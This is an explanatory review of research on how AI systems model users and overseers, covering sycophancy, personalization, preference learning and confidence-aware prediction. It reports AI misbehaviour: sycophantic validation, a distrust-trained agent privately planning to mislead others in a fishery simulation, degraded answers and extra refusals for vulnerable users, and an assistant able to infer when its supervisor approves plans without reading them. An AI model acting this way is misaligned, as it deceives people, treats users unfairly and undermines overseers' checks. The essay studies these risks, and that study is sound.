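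They then measured three forms of sycophancy in the replies: validation (comforting users and endorsing their feelings), indirectness (hedging when a clear statement would be better), and framing (accepting a doubtful premise). The more a model assumed that a user wanted emotional support, the more validating its reply tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.62. Assuming that the user was right had a correlation of 0.47 with accepting the user's framing.

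A correlation of 0.62 is substantial, but it doesn't show that the assumption caused the reply. A distressed message could lead a model both to record a need for support and to reply warmly, even if neither influenced the other. Writing down the assumptions may also have made the replies more sycophantic.

The researchers also applied the scores to eight long transcripts from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm after conversations in which an AI reinforced their delusions. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores for the assumptions linked to sycophancy rose as these conversations went on. Llama's fell, perhaps because it handles long texts less well. A rising score could be a model's mistake, or it could accurately reflect that the person was becoming more isolated. Even if the assumption was accurate, a reply that simply met the person's apparent need could still be harmful.

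### What happened when researchers changed the assumptions

Cheng and colleagues trained probes to predict the nine scores from the internal activity of two Llama models. To look for a causal link, they then steered the models along each probe's direction at several strengths and scored the new replies.

Most of the results fitted the hypothesis. Strengthening the six assumptions linked to sycophancy made replies more validating and more indirect. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made replies less validating and slightly less likely to accept a doubtful premise, but had no significant effect on indirectness.

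Objectivity was the exception, because models steered towards assuming that the user wanted it became more indirect. Cheng and colleagues suggest that weakening this assumption makes a model more opinionated, and therefore more direct. A model that tries to sound objective may present both sides when one is clearly right, so telling it to be objective might not produce the frank answer a user wants.

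Steering a model's assumptions about the user reduced reply quality less than steering directly against sycophancy. Direct steering lowered an automatic quality rating by up to 0.03, while steering the assumptions lowered it by at most 0.008 at the strengths the researchers used. This is a practical advantage for anyone who wants a less flattering chatbot, whatever the right explanation is.

The effects on factual errors and false beliefs about cancer were weak and inconsistent. One likely reason is that changing what a model assumes about a user can't give it medical knowledge it lacks. The automatic scoring of the factual answers was also imperfect.

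Cheng and colleagues caution that steering changed the replies but didn't establish that the network contains a single internal state corresponding to the assumption. An unidentified factor could cause both the assumption and the reply, or the probes could have detected features of language that tend to accompany the assumption. The second possibility seems quite plausible, because some of the probes learned to predict GPT-4o's or Gemini's scores from Llama's internal activity. Such a probe may respond to signs of distress in the message that any capable model would detect, rather than to a guess specific to Llama. The researchers also don't claim that the assumptions are beliefs in the ordinary sense.

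### What people expect from an AI

If models assume too often that people want reassurance, they may have learned this from the human conversations in their training data. Cheng and colleagues tested part of this explanation by asking two groups of people about the same messages. One group imagined asking an AI the question and chose whether they would mainly expect objective information, reassurance or emotional support. The other group judged what the person asking was mainly seeking, which the researchers took to represent a conversation between people.

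| Messages | Reassurance or emotional support, from a person | Reassurance or emotional support, from an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48 messages written to hint at a wish for validation | 94% | 58% |
| 50 posts from the Reddit forum | 68% | 54% |

The models' scores for validation-seeking averaged more than 0.72, so they seemed closer to what people expect from each other.

However, the two groups answered differently worded questions, one about their own expectations and the other about a stranger's wishes. Someone can want comfort and still expect analysis from a machine, so part of the gap may come from the wording. Even with an AI, more than half of the answers were reassurance or emotional support. A model that always assumed this would be right more often than not on both sets of messages, but wrong in more than four cases out of ten. The assumption is a reasonable guess about the majority,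 but it does harm when a model applies it to everyone.

Training on approval may be another source of the habit. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human preferences between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. This preference was often strongest where the user was right, so much of it was probably justified. A model could still learn from such data that agreement earns approval whether or not the user is right.

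Training with an AI judge can also make a model more likely to agree with users inappropriately. The same researchers trained a small model with a judge whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. This model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge had instructions to play those values down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

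Unwarranted reassurance can also affect how people behave. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a 2026 paper in *Science* co-written by three members of Cheng's group, found that sycophantic AI made people less inclined to act for the benefit of others and more dependent on the AI. Cheng and colleagues add that the harmful influence was stronger on people who saw AI as more objective. This makes the gap in expectations more serious, because someone who thinks a chatbot is neutral may mistake its reassurance for an impartial assessment.

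### When a model knows more about its user

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model flatters people less when it has more information about them and doesn't have to infer as much about what they want. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini in place of their usual one. They asked it an average of 90 questions each, on topics from coursework to food and personal finance.

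The researchers then gave five models ten situations adapted from the Reddit forum, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Other forum users had judged the original posters to be at fault. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no background, with two weeks of a student's conversations, or with a memory profile, a summary of the student drawn from those conversations.

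| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

A memory profile raised the share of replies in which Gemini sided with the user from 30% to roughly 75%. A profile doesn't always have this effect. GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly, though it still sided with the user in about 40% of replies. The Llama figures are less reliable than the others because more than a third of the students' conversation histories made the model produce nonsense, and the researchers had to exclude them.

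Understanding the user better doesn't seem to have caused the increase. For Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, students rated how well the model had described their personality, and these ratings weren't significantly correlated with agreement. Some models also became more agreeable when the researchers replaced the student's conversations with ones of the same length that contained nothing about the user. This filler raised the rate by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

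Knowing the user couldn't have helped the model much, because the test paired every student's background with the same ten situations. A memory profile therefore contained no evidence about who had behaved badly in them, and a good adviser would have set it aside. But the prompt that came with the profile included an instruction to personalize the reply, and agreeing with the user is an easy way to do that. Jain and colleagues also suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user.

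Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on topics such as taxes and immigration, with and without access to a student's conversations. The student then rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. Access to the conversations made no significant difference by itself. The match was closer only when the model had accurately inferred the student's politics. Ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher when the model's guess was very accurate than when it made no guess.

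In this case, a better model of the user made mirroring easier, because a system can't reflect views it hasn't detected. Correcting errors in that model would have given students explanations they liked more, but not necessarily more balanced ones. Whether that is good service or sycophancy depends on what the students wanted from the explanations, which the ratings don't show.

The study was small and used one simple method to produce all the memory profiles, so commercial memory features may behave differently. In a broader test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect. Putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Conversations with a different user also raised it, but a long analytical text lowered it slightly. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the increase, and including a person's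 conversations may encourage agreement even when that person isn't the current user.

Published tests may also understate how much sycophancy people encounter, because researchers usually reach models through developer interfaces. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, put the same questions to four models through those interfaces and the ordinary apps. Replies in the apps were generally more sycophantic, possibly because companies give their apps extra instructions to be warm and supportive. DeepSeek was an exception on one measure. It told both sides of the same conflict that they were not at fault in 82.3% of cases through the developer interface and 43% in the app.

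### What a model has read about users in general

A model also has expectations about people before a conversation begins. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) call its general expectations about users' intentions a social prior. In *Social Priors*, they ask whether these expectations come partly from what the model has read about people who use AI, since companies and journalists publish a great deal on the subject and much of it will end up in training data.

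Kumar and colleagues wrote four sets of about 12,000 documents each, in the style of news articles, research papers, policy briefs and forum threads. All four sets described the same tasks and differed only in users' usual motive. Depending on the set, researchers who asked an AI to review the literature wanted to help the public, advance their careers legitimately, simply get the review done, or hide contrary evidence and mislead funders. Kumar and colleagues then trained separate copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on each set. Below, the "trusting" model is the one trained on documents about helpful users, and the "distrustful" model is the one trained on documents about exploitative users.

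The distrustful model attributed negative intent to 78% of harmless requests and 99% of requests that could serve either a good or a bad purpose. None of the other models did so for more than 2% of harmless requests. The researchers added five earlier requests from the same person that suggested either good or exploitative purposes. With the other models, an exploitative history raised suspicion of ambiguous requests by 26 to 29 percentage points compared with a good one. The history made no difference with the distrustful model, so users couldn't reduce its suspicion by behaving well.

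The model had learned to expect bad intentions but not to withhold help because of them, so its suspicion didn't make it safer. It gave less help with harmless requests than the original model did and more help with malicious ones.

The researchers also had the models play a trust game. Each model starts with $10 and sends some of it to another player, who receives three times that amount and may return part of it. If the model sends $4, the other player gets $12 and might return $5, which leaves the model with $11. In some rounds, the model first saw a record of ten earlier exchanges. In others, a random device with the same record decided how much to return.

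| Who decides the return | Record | Trusting model sends | Distrustful model sends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person | generous | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| A user of AI assistants | generous | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A random device | generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A person | exploitative | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| A random device | exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The distrustful model was willing to take risks with a device but not with a person who had the same record, and it was especially wary of AI users, the group its training documents described. The trusting model also judged people poorly at times, despite its favorable view of them. It sent nothing to a person with three exploitative exchanges on record but $4.3 to one with ten, even though more evidence of exploitation should not make anyone more generous.

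Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with another open model, OLMo 3.1. The main pattern held: the trusting version sent an unfamiliar person $3.4 and the distrustful version sent $1.1. But the distrustful version predicted it would get slightly more money back than the trusting one did, $13.2 compared with $12.6, whereas in Qwen it had predicted less. The distrustful OLMo also did not send more than the trusting one to a device with an exploitative record. The models' predictions were therefore only loosely related to how much they sent, and the finer details of the Qwen results may be specific to Qwen.

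Training Qwen on documents about exploitative people also made it more exploitative. In a simulated fishery, five AI agents shared a lake and had to leave enough fish to breed. Groups of four ordinary agents and one trusting agent maintained the fish stock for a full year in 14 of 15 runs. When the fifth agent was distrustful instead, no group maintained the stock for the year, and in every run that agent's private notes included a plan to mislead the others. A version trained on documents without descriptions of badly behaved AI caused the same collapse, which suggests that the model was not simply copying such descriptions.

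When exploitative documents made up just 1% of the training text and ordinary web pages the rest, the model endorsed the hostile account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web pages alone. But the documents were synthetic and deliberately one-sided, and the researchers trained only two mid-sized models. All the leading commercial models they surveyed attributed the largest share of AI use to people pursuing their own legitimate goals.

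The distrustful Qwen was also the least sycophantic of the models on all three of Cheng and colleagues' measures, and the distrustful OLMo was the least sycophantic on validation and framing. Yet the distrustful Qwen was more likely than the others to assume that users wanted validation instead of objectivity, an assumption that had made replies more validating in Cheng and colleagues' steering experiments. Its other assumptions about users may explain why it was less sycophantic anyway. For example, one user, who had done a lot for a husband since the start of the year, wondered whether it would be wrong not to help him negotiate a discount on a car repair. The original model described someone who felt unappreciated and wanted balance, while the distrustful model described someone using the favor "as a tool for emotional leverage". A model may have less reason to validate users if it treats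 their wish for validation as a tactic rather than a need.

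## Why one model of a person does not fit everyone

In 1950 the US Air Force measured the bodies of its flying personnel, and one of its scientists, Gilbert Daniels, then searched the records for an average man. *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952) used ten measurements that matter for clothing. A man counted as average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a range that included roughly the middle 25% to 30% of the group on most measurements. Of 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of those 302 also had average sleeve length. Two men were left after nine measurements and none after ten.

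Even the two people who came closest to average were not very average. Of the 100 measurements Daniels examined for one of them, 62 fell within the middle 40% of the population, 29 below it and 9 above it.

Body measurements are related, since tall men tend to have long arms, so six men remained after seven steps, when fewer than one would have been expected if the measurements were unrelated. But the relationship was too weak for any of them to pass all ten. Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with a slightly wider band in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*. Three of 6,068 American military personnel passed all ten steps, all of them men, and none of 2,391 civilians did. The count depends on the number of measurements and on the width of the band, which Daniels admitted was arbitrary.

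A model of a person that uses average values has the same problem. Suppose the averages are accurate for 70% of people on each of the five parts listed in the first section. If the parts are independent, the averages are accurate on all five for only 17% of people.

### Averages that describe nobody

An average learning curve can also have a shape that no individual's curve has. Suppose two trainee operators each make 100 mistakes in their first session. In each later session, operator A makes half as many mistakes as in the one before, and operator B makes 10% fewer.

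| Session | Operator A | Operator B | Average | Drop in the average since the previous session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | |
| 1 | 50 | 90 | 70 | 30% |
| 2 | 25 | 81 | 53 | 24% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 73 | 43 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 35 | 17.5 | 10% |

Each operator improves at a constant rate, but the average improves more and more slowly because A soon stops making mistakes and most of the remaining mistakes are B's. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that trainees' progress levels off.

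Psychologists may have made this mistake about learning in general. They had long described improvement with practice as a power function, in which gains slow down, until several researchers reported that individuals follow an exponential curve like A's and B's. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* reconciles the two findings with a simulation study by R. B. Anderson, in which averaging individual curves of many shapes tended to produce something like a power function.

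William Estes warned in 1956 that any average curve could have come from endlessly many different sets of individual curves. He still wanted psychologists to use averages, which can test a theory if the theory predicts what the average of such individuals should look like. The danger is in assuming that the average describes any one person. If three plant supervisors each suddenly stop checking an AI assistant's log, on days 10, 20 and 30, the average shows a gradual decline. An assistant that sends a reminder when average checking falls below half will send it on day 20, when the first supervisor has already been approving plans without checking the log for ten days.

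### Fitting a model to each person

Researchers can build a separate version of an operator model for each person. Some do this in ACT-R, a framework for simulating how people remember things and choose actions. In *Modeling individual differences in working memory performance*, Daily, Lovett and Reder (2001) argue that this is the only way to tell whether a model captures any one person's behavior rather than a mixture of several people's.

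Their models vary one number, W, which stands for working-memory capacity, the ability to keep information available while using it. In ACT-R, each memory has an activation:

activation = base level + (W/n) × (total strength of the memory's links to the n things the person is attending to)

The probability of recalling the memory is 1 / (1 + exp(−(activation − threshold)/noise)). Attending to more things spreads W more thinly, which lowers the chance of recall, and does so sooner in people with a low W. Suppose a memory has a base level of 1 and one link of strength 3, the threshold is 2 and the noise is 0.25. Someone with a W of 1.1 recalls it 93% of the time when attending to two things and 60% of the time when attending to three. For someone with a W of 0.8, the figures are 69% and 31%.

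Lovett, Daily and Reder, in *A Source Activation Theory of Working Memory*, tested whether a person's W from one task predicts their performance on another. They estimated W for twenty people from a task in which each person read out rapid strings of letters and digits and then recalled the digits. The same people then watched a long sequence of letters and said whether each one matched the letter one, two or three places back. With the personal values of W, the model accounted for 79% of the variation in the second task, compared with 68% when everyone had the default value of 1. Fitting new values of W to the second task did no better than 79%.

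Most of that success came from what people have in common. Everyone finds three letters back harder than one, so a model that treated people as identical already did fairly well, and the personal values explained about a third of what that model left unexplained. The result also covers only nine of the 20 people. The other eleven said afterwards that they had gone by whether a letter felt familiar instead of keeping a list of letters in mind. The model didn't describe that strategy, and W was unrelated to their accuracy.

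Taatgen (2001) distinguishes two ways in which people differ. They differ in capacities such as working memory, which a designer can represent by changing a number in the model, and in what they know and how they approach a task, which may require a different model. The engineers at Delft who gave each person separate gains had a similar problem, since no setting of their trigger worked for two of the seven people.

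Rehling, Demiral and colleagues, in *Modeling Individual Difference Factors in a Complex Task Environment*, planned to extend the method from memory tests to a simplified air traffic job. Players accept aircraft entering their zone and hand over those leaving it, and an aircraft that reaches the border without a handover stops and counts as an error. Short tests would measure each person's W and movement speed, and the researchers would put both numbers into an existing ACT-R model of the job. If this works, an employer could predict how someone will cope with a heavier workload or a new screen without testing them on it. The 2003 paper describes the early comparisons as encouraging but gives no sample size or accuracy figures, so it is weak evidence that the method works. The researchers also chose a job that leaves little room for different strategies, and they expected more difficulty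 with jobs that allow many.

People use different strategies even in very simple tasks. In *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, Haile, Prat and Stocco had 83 students learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture, then compared each student's results with four models. One model learned only habits, through reward, and another used only memories of earlier attempts. The other two combined habit and memory, one by switching to whichever was working better and the other by keeping a fixed preference.

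The students' average results looked like those of a person who uses both memory and habit. But the memory-only model fitted 36% of the students best, and the habit-only model fitted another 10 students best, so nearly half of them didn't match that average pattern. Haile and colleagues penalized the combined models for having more adjustable numbers, and they measured how well the models fitted existing data, which Roberts and Pashler would regard as weak evidence. The split between groups could therefore shift in a new test, but it seems unlikely that everyone would end up in the same group.

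Even an average of one person's behavior can mislead. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes someone guessing whether hidden cards were high or low. The researchers' model tends to repeat guesses stored in its memory as wins. They could adjust it to match how often this person repeated a guess overall. But the person repeated guesses more often after losing than after winning, and no adjustment made the model reproduce that pattern well. An AI assistant could similarly have a correct overall figure for how often its supervisor overrules it and still be wrong about when the supervisor will do so.

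### Slow drivers and the safety margin

Stocco and colleagues also show one person's response times in a memory experiment, where a single very slow answer raised the average from 10.9 to 18.4 seconds. A psychologist may want to limit that answer's influence, but an engineer who relies on the person to answer in time should be more interested in it than in all the others. Daniels made the same point about doorways. A doorway built to the average height would make every taller man stoop, while one built for a man of 6 feet 1 inch would let 95% of the Air Force's flyers through upright.

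Automated cars that hand control back to the driver need to give enough warning for slow drivers. Suppose the cars give seven seconds' warning to 100 drivers. If every driver takes over in 2.5 seconds, the warning is long enough. If 95 drivers take 2 seconds and five take 12, the average is still 2.5 seconds, but five cars have nobody driving them when the warning ends.

Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control from an automated car. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening. Their response times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Some of the slow drivers may have seen no reason to hurry, but a car designed for a takeover within seven seconds still needs to allow for slower responses.

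Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). On average, drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device or looking at something else, and when the alert included a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. Studies with longer average times also had a wider spread, so adding a fixed allowance to the average covers a smaller share of drivers when the average is longer. Suppose times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half the average. For attentive drivers who average 2 seconds, an allowance of 2 more seconds covers 98% of them. For distracted drivers who average 6 seconds, the same allowance covers only 75%. Real take-over times usually include more very slow responses than a bell curve would.

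The meta-analysis also found that people take over faster after they have already done so in the same experiment. An average over repeated trials will therefore underestimate the response time of a driver who has used the automation for months and never had to take over. A margin based on the slowest 1% of responses has the same problem if those responses come from practiced participants.

### Raters who want different things

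A car can allow for drivers who react slowly by giving every driver more warning. When people want different things, there may be no similarly cautious choice, and training an AI system on human approval usually pools their judgments anyway. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied the effect of this pooling in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as the rater's profession or the instructions they were following.

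Suppose an AI assistant can report an incident at a plant in one line, in a one-page summary or as a full log. Sixty percent of the raters are shift supervisors, who prefer the one-line report to the summary and the summary to the log. The other 40% are safety engineers, who prefer the summary to the log and the log to the one-line report. The developers collect equal numbers of comparisons for each pair of formats and don't record who made them.

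| Report | Beats the line | Beats the summary | Beats the log | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One line | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Summary | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Full log | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule whose scores are in the last column. The reward model therefore puts the summary first, the line second and the log last, an order no rater gave. It also puts the summary above the line although most raters prefer the line. If the developers had left out the log, which nobody puts first, the line would have ranked first.

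The summary may be a decent compromise here, but the rule doesn't guarantee one. Suppose three equally large groups of raters each have their own favorite answer, and everybody ranks a bland fourth answer second. The bland answer wins 67% of its comparisons. Each favorite wins all of its comparisons in one group but few in the others, for an average of 44%. Training then produces the bland answer for everyone, even if it is nearly useless to all three groups, because comparisons record only which answer is better, not whether either is good.

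More ratings don't help, because the model wrongly assumes that a single set of values produced them. In the incident example, the best-fitting Boltzmann model predicts that raters prefer the summary to the line 58% of the time, but they actually prefer it 40% of the time. A developer who checked the predictions for each pair would notice this error with three reports, but this check rarely works with millions of different answers, because hardly any pair comes up twice.

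Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range is a sign that raters disagree, but it doesn't show who is on which side. In a public dataset, the method detected the conflict between raters who had judged helpfulness and those who had judged harmlessness. The researchers also tested the reward model on answers to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. When they judged each answer by the low end of its range, the reward model less often scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

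Other researchers want the reward model to differ between people. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns a small set of reward functions from everyone's data and describes each person as a weighted mixture of them. One function might favor brevity and another detail. For a new user, the system only has to estimate the weights from a few choices, which takes much less data than learning that user's values from scratch. But it can't represent someone who cares about something outside the shared set, which is the missing-feature problem that Milli and colleagues found in AIs that take orders.

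Preference data may not capture how people differ. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. Raters usually compare answers generated by such models. If those answers all reflect similar values, raters with different values cannot express them, and even a reward model that can represent each rater's preferences will learn that they mostly agree. In the study, asking the models for deliberately varied answers made the differences much easier to learn.

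### Simulated people

Some researchers hope to question fewer people by having language models answer in their place. But a model can match a group's overall answers and still be wrong about many of its members. Suppose 75 of 100 people would say yes to a question. A simulation that answers yes for everybody is right about 75% of the individuals but doesn't distinguish between them. One that answers yes for 75 people chosen at random, and no for the rest, matches the group's split exactly but is right about only 62.5% of the individuals on average.

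The distinction explains the results of *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), by Peng, Toubia and colleagues. A digital twin here is a language model meant to answer as a particular person would, based on that person's earlier answers to hundreds of questions. In 19 studies, the twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but their correlation with the real people's answers was only about 0.2. Simulated people built only from demographic facts were just as accurate. The personal details raised the correlation, so they contained some information about how people differed, but the twins' answers reflected little of it.

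An earlier project, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), had looked more promising. It based each simulation on a two-hour interview. The simulations matched people's answers to a large social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This comparison is sensible because a simulation can't be expected to match a person's answers better than the person does. But on a survey where most people answer many of the questions the same way, a simulation can score well by predicting the most common answers, so the 85% figure doesn't measure how well the simulations captured each individual. Simulations given only demographic facts scored about 71% on the same scale.

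A simulation of the group may be good enough for a developer who wants to know whether users will generally prefer one design, but it is a poor substitute for a particular overseer. If a twin is right about three approvals in four because most people approve most things, it is of very little use for predicting which bad plan this supervisor would approve.

### Users who get worse answers

Such models are more accurate for some people than for others. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. A model can therefore have a low average error but a large error for the people it has the least information about.

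Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested whether chatbots also give some people worse answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), they asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 factual questions accompanied by short invented biographies of the user. The models tended to be less accurate and less truthful when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or an origin outside the United States. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated foreign user, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

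These models are now old, and most real users give weaker cues than an explicit biography. But adapting to a person is no improvement if the model has learned to change the wrong thing. The questions had correct answers that didn't depend on who was asking, so a model that adapted well to a less educated user would have explained the same answer in simpler words.

### What a personal model costs

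Modeling each person separately reduces error on average, but how much it helps depends on how much data there is about the person. Suppose supervisors' typical response times vary with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, while one supervisor's responses vary from alarm to alarm with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. An assistant that uses the average of all supervisors will typically be wrong by 20 seconds about a given supervisor's typical response time. If it uses only that supervisor's own record, its typical error is 60 seconds after one alarm, and it needs nine alarms to match the 20-second error it would get from using the average.

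The assistant does better by combining the group's average with the personal record. It can give the personal record a weight of n/(n + 9) after n alarms, and the group's average the rest. After nine alarms the two count equally, and the typical error is 14 seconds. This estimate is never worse than the group's average, provided the assistant has the right figures for how much people vary. So lack of data is not a good reason to treat everyone alike, although it limits how accurate a personal model can be.

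A supervisor's personal record is least informative about emergencies, where safety depends most on predicting their response. A supervisor may answer hundreds of routine alarms a year but face a real emergency only once in a career. Their record therefore provides plenty of evidence about how they handle routine alarms but almost none about how they would handle an emergency, when they may respond more slowly. For rare events, an engineer still has to plan for the slowest responders in the group, regardless of the supervisor's own record.

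A more serious objection is that data about one person can also be misused. The chatbots that learned to give harmful advice only to gullible users needed a way to identify them, and a detailed personal model provides one. The useful data can't always be separated from the rest. An assistant that knows how long its supervisor takes to respond at each hour of the night can wait long enough for an answer, but it can also work out when the supervisor is most likely to approve a plan without reading it.

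## Ways to limit the harm from wrong human models

An AI's model of its supervisor will sometimes be wrong, no matter how much information engineers collect about that person. Engineers can limit the damage by building an AI that notices when its predictions fail, asks people what they want, or lets them correct what it has inferred. A more radical proposal is to build AI that models people as little as possible.

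### Noticing that the model does not fit

Suppose a small drone is crossing a room while someone walks towards a door. The drone predicts that the person will walk straight to it, but the person swerves around spilled coffee that isn't in the drone's model. If the drone keeps relying on that prediction, it may fly into the person's new path. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which the drone keeps checking how well its predictions match what the person does.

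They do this with beta, the number in the Boltzmann rule that usually stands for how reliably a person picks the better option. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the drone's confidence in its own model. Someone avoiding a spill is behaving sensibly, and looks erratic only to a drone that can't see the spill. After each step the person takes, the drone updates its belief about beta:

new belief in a value of beta ∝ old belief × probability of the observed step under that value

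The drone does this for about ten values of beta. Between steps, it moves its beliefs in these values back towards being equal, so that older observations count for less. Its forecast is an average over all the values, weighted by belief. It rejects any point on its route where the chance of a collision is above 1%.

Suppose the person can step straight ahead, left or right, and a sidestep is worth 1 less than a step ahead. If beta is 6, each sidestep has a probability of about 0.25%. If beta is 0, all three directions are equally likely. The drone initially assigns a 98% probability to beta being 6 and 2% to beta being 0, so it predicts a 0.9% chance of a step to the left and would fly on that side. Then the person steps left. The probability the drone assigns to beta being 6 drops to 27%, the predicted chance of another step left rises to 25%, and the drone keeps away. A drone with beta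 fixed at 6 would still predict a 0.25% chance.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. When the drone's model was complete, updating beta made little difference. When people had to avoid a spill, the drone that updated beta almost always kept a safe distance. Drones with beta fixed at a high or low value came closer to the person and took longer to arrive. When people walked to a destination the drone didn't know about, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that updated beta arrived several seconds sooner.

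The drone with permanently low confidence (a low beta) probably came too close because a low beta predicts random steps, which mostly cancel out, so the forecast stays near the person's current position. Someone walking around a spill is instead heading toward a destination. A low beta is therefore still a model of the person, and it can also be wrong.

The model did not include people's reactions to the drone, and the people in the recordings could not react to it. The researchers also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration.

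*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety monitor, a program that takes over from a car's planner when a collision is close. Traditional monitors guard against everything the other driver could physically do, so they may stop a car from merging even when the other driver is responding by making room. Tian and colleagues' monitor ignores maneuvers that are very unlikely according to its model of the driver, but guards against them again if the driver stops behaving as predicted. They tested it with simulated drivers at a roundabout.

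| Safety monitor | Driver | Collisions | Override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guards against everything | as modeled | 0% | 23.3 |
| Guards against everything | distracted | 0% | 42.1 |
| Uses the model and checks its fit | as modeled | 0% | 4.7 |
| Uses the model and checks its fit | distracted | 0% | 41.7 |
| Uses the model without checking | distracted | 25% | 11.3 |
| Checks its fit, but assumes drivers ignore the car | reacts to the car | 0% | 24.7 |

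Trusting the model without checking it caused collisions in a quarter of the encounters with a distracted driver. The monitor in the last row checked its model, but the model was wrong about every driver who reacted to the car. Its confidence in the model therefore stayed low, and it intervened about as often as a monitor with no model. Checking kept the car safe even with a poor model, but the car was efficient only with a better one.

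In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested the most recent version on a real robot in a room with up to five people. They sped up the calculation by simulating 8,192 possible paths for each person on a graphics chip. With several people present, the forecasts covered most of the free space and the robot became too cautious, so the researchers had it rule out fast movement by anyone standing still. This helped, but it brought back a rigid assumption. The robot gives zero probability to a standing person suddenly dashing, whatever the value of beta, even when it has strong doubts about its model.

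Lu and colleagues report near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and real behavior. People also changed course in response to the robot, which made them harder to predict.

A plant assistant could use the same approach. If a supervisor who usually answers within a minute has not answered two warnings, the assistant should stop relying on an answer and leave the pump off until someone has closed the valve. But the assistant becomes cautious only after the supervisor does something unexpected, so this approach protects against the third missed warning better than against the first.

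### Corrections that the AI cannot explain

The same check can help an AI that is learning what people want. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), 12 people guided a robot arm as it moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot could represent only three goals: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and avoiding a laptop. When people steered around the laptop, the robot was confident of the right goal in ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the robot could not represent, the robot correctly had little confidence in any of its three goals.

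The method failed when people started from a different position. Some paths that avoided a person's body then also avoided the laptop, so the robot became confident that these people were protecting it. The check detects a wrong model only if the model makes people's behavior look strange. It would not have helped the plant assistant that concluded its supervisor preferred patches to repairs, because the assistant predicted the supervisor's choices perfectly.

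The researchers call this perhaps their biggest limitation, and say it gets worse as models become more flexible, since some goal will nearly always fit. More varied data helps, as other people's paths from the same starting position ignored the laptop, and the robot was less confident when it considered all 12 demonstrations together. But a large neural network is about as flexible as a model can be, so a good fit to an overseer's behavior is little reassurance.

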